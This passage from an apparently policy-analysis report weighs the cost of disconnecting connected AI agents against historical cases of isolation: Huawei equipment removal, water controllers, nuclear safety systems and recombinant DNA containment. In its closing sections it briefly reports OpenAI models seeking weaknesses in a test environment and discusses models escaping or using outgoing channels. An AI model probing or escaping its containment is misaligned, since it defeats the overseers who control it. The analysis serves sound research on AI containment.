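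The paper takes this as a sign of switching costs. But customers can change models fairly easily on OpenRouter, so they may have paid more because they thought the closed models were better. The paper also mentions a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek, and concludes that switching costs "are not insurmountable".

*Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) measured one of these costs. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, so a customer with a long history loses this discount by leaving. For a history of 200,000 tokens, the first request to a new provider cost about 26 times as much as another request to the old one. The lost discount accounted for almost all of this difference. When neither provider had stored the history, the new one was 44% cheaper. The new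 provider also offered a discount on repeated text, so a customer would pay the high price mainly for the first request.

Changing providers also has less visible costs. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that MCP makes the change cheaper, but that sign-in systems and interfaces remain partly specific to each provider, and saved memories are costly to move. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that a firm may depend on one provider because it built a product around one model's features. Software that directs requests to different models can reduce this dependence.

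All this evidence is about replacing one connected model with another. A firm that swaps Claude for DeepSeek can keep its agents' access to email, code and databases, and if it uses MCP, it may barely need to change the connections.

Disconnecting AI agents from companies' systems could be expensive. Adobe would need a new way to build pages, and Nuro would need a new way to do its overnight research. The maintainers of MCP say that programmers spend most of their integration time on authorisation, which means deciding which software may access what. A firm that disconnected its agents and later reconnected them might have to repeat some of that work.

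Going back to asking people to approve each action would also be difficult. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because frequent approval requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of five commercial agents, found that the only alternative to asking users was often an AI reviewer that they might have little control over. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another alternative, a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools, but calls it "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. These difficulties continue for as long as a firm restricts its agent, and a firm that had never used a connected agent would face many of them too.

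The MCP project's history gives a rough idea of how long an orderly withdrawal takes. In July 2026 its maintainers replaced the core of the protocol, which broke some existing software. They acknowledged "some migration cost", but several large firms supported the new version immediately. Those firms had a reason to cooperate, since the new version made their connected products easier to run. The maintainers also promised at least twelve months' notice before removing features. That would be far too long to wait before withdrawing a dangerous connection, but the maintainers chose the period for convenience, not because a faster change was impossible.

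Companies can act much faster when they want to. An administrator can turn off auto mode for a whole organisation with one setting. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% of respondents said they already restricted what their agents could access. The suspension of Fable 5 also showed that suspending a model is technically easy, but it gave little evidence of the cost to customers.

### Why adoption does not establish lock-in

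All three hypotheses predict heavy use of connected agents, so counting downloads or users can't separate them.

Anthropic's figure of 25% more code changes illustrates the problem. Suppose a team completes 100 changes a month without connected agents and 125 with them. If it disconnects and its output immediately falls to 100, it loses the value of the connection, *V* in the earlier decision rule, but has no switching cost. If its output instead falls to 80 for two months while people relearn old methods and rebuild their tools, then recovers to 100, the switching cost, *S*, is the 40 changes lost below the normal level. Only the second case is lock-in, but a survey taken while the team was still connected would produce the same result in both. The 25% is also an uncertain measure of value, because faster teams may have been more likely to adopt auto mode.

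None of these studies tracks firms as they disconnect their agents, and nobody appears to have directly measured and published what disconnecting costs. The lock-in hypothesis therefore has reasonable support on timing, at least for the standard and the first products, but very little support on cost.

Anthropic's plan to make auto mode the default for large companies offers a partial test of how much companies depend on AI agents. Some administrators will turn it off, and researchers could compare the change in their teams' output with the change at firms that kept it on. The firms that depend on agents least would be the most likely to opt out, so the comparison would probably understate how much output other firms would lose. It would also measure only the effect of losing unattended work. To measure the effect of disconnection, researchers would need firms that cut their agents off from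 the internet and other software, preferably for a reason unrelated to how much they relied on that access, such as a government order or a long outage.

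## Attempts to disconnect or isolate other technologies

Nobody appears to have measured what it costs firms to disconnect their AI agents, but people have tried to disconnect or isolate other technologies, and some recorded what it cost. Four cases are useful: Chinese equipment in American telecoms networks, the controllers that run water systems, the safety systems of nuclear reactors, and recombinant DNA. For each, we can ask whether people began by connecting the technology or by containing it, what they knew about the danger, what changed, and what reversing the arrangement cost.

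### Huawei and ZTE equipment

Smaller American carriers had bought cheap network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, according to a report on the site techyes. US lawmakers came to fear that China could use it for spying, because Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. Both companies deny that their equipment is a risk, according to *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (Neenan, 2026). A law signed in 2020 set up a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) programme to pay smaller carriers to remove and replace the equipment.

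Congress initially provided $1.9 billion to reimburse carriers, but the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts their approved cost estimates at $4.98 billion. At first the FCC could therefore cover only about 39.5% of approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*. In December 2024, Congress authorised a loan for the missing $3.08 billion, which the FCC later repaid from an auction of radio spectrum.

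The law gave carriers one year from their first payment to finish the work. The FCC extended this deadline repeatedly while money was short, then gave most carriers until 8 May 2026 once it could pay them in full. By 15 June, carriers had certified that the work was complete for only 53 of 126 applications, or 42%.

Carriers also faced obstacles besides money. In the latest progress reports, about 35% had trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% were short of workers, 15% had problems with the weather, and 11% had difficulty with permits or access to sites. The FCC granted 30 extensions during the summer and four more in September, one of them until March 2027. It approved another 14 in October (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *FCC OKs 14 More 'Rip And Replace' Extensions*).

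This is the closest the four cases come to a measured switching cost. The carriers replaced their old equipment with equipment that does the same job, so most of the cost came from making the change, not from losing a useful service. But $4.98 billion is an estimate, and by the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved claims for $1.49 billion, or 30% of it. The gap may exist because carriers claim the money long after doing the work, because the smaller projects finished first, or because the estimates were too high. Some carriers would also have had to buy new equipment eventually anyway.

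The case gives the lock-in hypothesis partial support. Integration did not stop the government from ordering the removal, but it made the removal slow, and delay has its own cost. Suppose the equipment carries a 5% chance of serious harm each year. If carriers remove it after one year, the total risk is 5%, but if they take six years, it is about 26%. (The 5% is invented.)

It is also hard to check that unwanted equipment is gone. A Utah carrier admitted it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its old equipment and paid $11,000 to settle, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. The FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty for another company that refused to let inspectors in.

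The years that carriers needed to change suppliers are a poor forecast of how long it would take to disconnect AI agents. The carriers stayed online throughout, which is more like replacing Claude with another connected model than like doing without one. They also had to send workers to physical sites, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone from its own offices.

### Controllers in water systems

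Water utilities run their pumps and valves with small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers. Many of these controllers are online through cellular modems, so staff or contractors can check equipment without driving to it. According to the security blog breached.company (2026), the sector assumed for two decades that a utility serving 1,700 people was too small to be worth attacking. In a talk reported by the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, the entrepreneur Erik Vaughan said he thinks ordinary network defences also relied on attackers being slow. A skilled person needed weeks to find a single badly configured machine, and he argues that AI has removed this protection.

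Utilities had some warning. In 2023 a group called the CyberAv3ngers changed default passwords on controllers and put political messages on operators' screens, according to an analyst quoted in SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. On 7 April 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency and three other US agencies warned that attackers linked to Iran were exploiting control equipment at water systems and sometimes disrupting it (EPA, 2026). Censys, a company that scans the internet, then found 5,219 exposed Rockwell Automation controllers, nearly 3,900 of them in the United States, according to the security blog infosecge (2026). That count covers only one manufacturer but includes controllers in every industry, so it does not show how many water systems were exposed.

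On 26 and 27 July attackers hit more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. They locked operators out by changing passwords and disconnected controllers by changing their network addresses. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) reported that such attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The FBI also reported flooding and loss of water pressure, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). CISA later counted more than 100 exposed systems that attackers had hit in July (Paganini, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, 2026). Two groups linked to Iran claimed responsibility for the Minnesota attack, but the FBI's public warning did not name a culprit.

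The attackers accidentally ran a rough version of the experiment missing for AI agents by cutting off customers who had not chosen to disconnect. One treatment plant went offline for a few hours, and other utilities ran their equipment by hand. CISA said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. That seems a little generous given the boil-water notices, but it suggests that many utilities could cope for a while without their connected controllers. They could because their staff still knew how to run the equipment by hand. A firm whose staff have left a task to AI agents for several years might have more difficulty.

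CISA urged utilities to take controllers off the public internet "as soon as possible". Utilities could keep most of the convenience of remote access by routing it through a secure gateway. Under the earlier decision rule, many should have done this long before July. One reason they hadn't is that some did not know what was connected. CISA warned that operators, vendors or contractors might have installed unrecorded modems that routine scans might miss.

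The decision rule leaves out this problem because it assumes the owner knows which connections exist. AI developers have made the same mistake. Anthropic, for example, wrongly believed that its partner's tests had no internet access. The problem is probably worse for customers, whose staff can connect an agent to another service without telling anyone.

### Nuclear reactor safety systems

NEI's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, from the industry's policy organisation, describes nuclear plants' critical safety and security systems as isolated from the internet. Plants divide their other networks into zones and control what passes between them. Some use a data diode, hardware that physically allows data to flow in only one direction, so that engineers can read measurements outside the zone but nobody can send commands back in.

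The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its cybersecurity rules in March 2009. According to the security company Industrial Defender, operators have since had to provide "high assurance" that they adequately protect their safety, security and emergency response systems, and the equipment that supports them, against cyberattack. The NRC must approve each operator's plan, and inspectors later check how well the operator's programme works.

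The NRC's rule requires operators to protect their systems but does not simply ban connections. The NRC's 2010 guide describes one acceptable approach and lets operators use other methods if they meet the rule, although Vaughan said that the NRC requires either a data diode or an air gap around reactor safety systems. Operators isolate their most critical systems to provide the required protection.

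The arrangement has lasted for 17 years, despite some resistance. In 2014 the industry asked the NRC to reword the rule to focus on preventing radiological sabotage. NEI argued that this would stop plants from diverting resources from the most important equipment. The industry disputed how far the rule should extend, but still presented the isolation of critical systems as its first line of defence.

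New pressures may be harder to resist. Pawar, Lawrence and colleagues warn that analytics software, vendors and neighbouring data centres could erode the separation between networks. They work for technology and security companies, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. Vaughan gave a similar example from the electricity grid, where a GE Vernova product links control systems to ordinary company software so that AI can analyse control-room data.

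Isolation can evidently last for many years where a regulator enforces it, though other factors may also have helped. Operators kept the critical systems separate from the start, so they did not have to rebuild them. A reactor accident could also ruin the plant's owner, which gives the owner a strong reason to be careful even without a regulator. A developer of dangerous AI might bear a much smaller share of the harm.

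### Recombinant DNA

In recombinant DNA research, scientists began with containment and relaxed it later, the reverse of what AI developers did. The technique, first reported in 1972, transfers genes between species. Some scientists worried that they might accidentally make harmless bacteria resist antibiotics, produce toxins or cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. According to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), everyone complied.

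About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. With very little data, they recommended that most experiments go ahead, on two principles that *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises: researchers should make containment an essential part of an experiment's design, and should match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The risk-sensitive hypothesis predicts that AI developers will behave in much the same way.

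The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment. The lowest was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, and the highest had scientists work through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The guidelines also used biological containment, which meant working with bacteria that would probably die if they escaped. For example, scientists could alter a strain so that it could not tolerate sunlight and needed nutrients that are scarce in nature.

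Some scientists resented the burden of precautions. At an earlier Asilomar meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale warned that precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. He thought researchers should "accept some risk".

NIH soon relaxed the guidelines. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, called K-12, was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that NIH lowered the containment requirements in December 1978 and twice more in 1980. In July 1981, five years after issuing the first guidelines, it exempted research with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies.

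NIH also had a clear procedure for relaxing its guidelines. Anyone could propose a change, and NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public. OpenAI, by contrast, has not said what evidence would justify restoring internet access during training. In 1981, David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed making the NIH guidelines voluntary, but the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

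By 1995, scientists had carried out millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health, and most of the work was unregulated. Berg and Singer considered this a success for adjusting rules as knowledge grows. They had some reason to judge the effort favorably because they had helped lead it, but the dates support their view.

The case shows that researchers can accept burdensome containment before anyone is hurt. But commercial pressure was weaker than it is in AI, because useful products took longer to arrive than scientists had expected. The feared danger also never appeared, so we can't tell whether scientists would have kept strict containment for a technology that proved both very profitable and dangerous.

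Writers on AI risk had noticed the parallel by 2015, when MIRI's *The Asilomar Conference* announced a study by Katja Grace on whether the usual story of scientists acting in advance was true and what AI researchers could learn from it.

### Regulation, visible harm and the number of parties

| Technology | Starting position | What people knew of the danger | What changed | Result and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
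| Huawei and ZTE equipment | Connected because it was cheap | Lawmakers later feared spying | A removal law in 2020, full funding in 2025 | 42% of applications complete by June 2026; estimated cost $4.98 billion |
| Water controllers | Connected for convenience | Attacks on small utilities seemed unlikely | Attacks from 2023, over 100 in July 2026 | Official advice to disconnect; total cost unknown |
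| Reactor safety systems | Kept separate | The possible harm was obvious | A stricter cybersecurity rule in 2009 | Isolation continues, so there has been no reversal |
| Recombinant DNA | Contained | Scientists had little data | Evidence that the risk was low | NIH lifted most restrictions; some research delayed |

Binding rules seem to help a great deal, but they don't work well without funding. Nuclear operators had to satisfy an inspector, while many water utilities received only warnings. The law required carriers to remove Huawei equipment, but progress was slow while the FCC could pay for only part of the work. By January 2024, before full funding arrived, only five participants had finished, according to techyes. A government that ordered firms to disconnect AI agents might face the same problem if it expected small firms to pay the whole cost.

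A rule can be binding without being a law. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that NIH could still enforce its guidelines because it funded the vast majority of the research and could withhold the money. Many private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

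Visible harm matters less consistently. Berg's committee and Congress both acted on dangers that had caused no publicly documented disaster. Many water utilities still left their controllers exposed despite attacks on utilities since 2023. Jones (2026) reports in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water* that support for stricter oversight and more funding grew after the July 2026 attacks. Harm can therefore create political support for containment without getting anyone to disconnect. OpenAI and Anthropic did isolate their models after the 2026 incidents, perhaps because they were responsible for the harm and could fix much of the problem themselves.

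The number of parties who must act also matters, but whether someone has influence over all of them matters more. Thousands of laboratories worked with recombinant DNA, but most of those in the United States depended on the same funder. CISA could only advise the thousands of water utilities, which choose their own equipment and contractors.

AI developers have more control over their customers than CISA has over utilities, except where those customers run open-weight models. But no organisation has the kind of influence over all the leading developers that NIH had over American biologists. The cases suggest that isolation is much more feasible within one company than across the whole industry, at least until a regulator or a major funder can require it.

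### Limits of the comparison

These four cases are not a representative sample. They are useful partly because they turned out differently and left good records, and another choice of technologies could make disconnection look easier or harder. Four cases are also too few to separate the causes of the different outcomes. For example, nuclear plants differ from water utilities in regulation, but also in wealth, number and the harm an accident could do.

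None of these technologies acts against its own isolation. Water systems and reactors need protection from outsiders, so a data diode, which lets measurements out but blocks incoming commands, works well. With a dangerous AI model, outgoing channels are also a risk, because the model itself might use them.

Even ordinary air gaps sometimes fail. The Stuxnet malware got into an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection, and CISA's assessors found that air gaps around election systems were often merely assumed. Vaughan accepts this, but argues that an attacker still needs a person, a plan and physical access to cross a real gap. His argument doesn't apply when the attacker is software already running inside the network, which is why he also opposes installing AI within isolated networks.

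Recombinant DNA is the closest of the four to AI in this respect, because the bacteria were inside the container and could multiply if they escaped. But bacteria do not look for weaknesses in a laboratory, as OpenAI's models did in its test environment. Scientists could also weaken a strain so that it would probably die outside, whereas AI developers have no equally dependable way to make a capable model harmless if it escapes.
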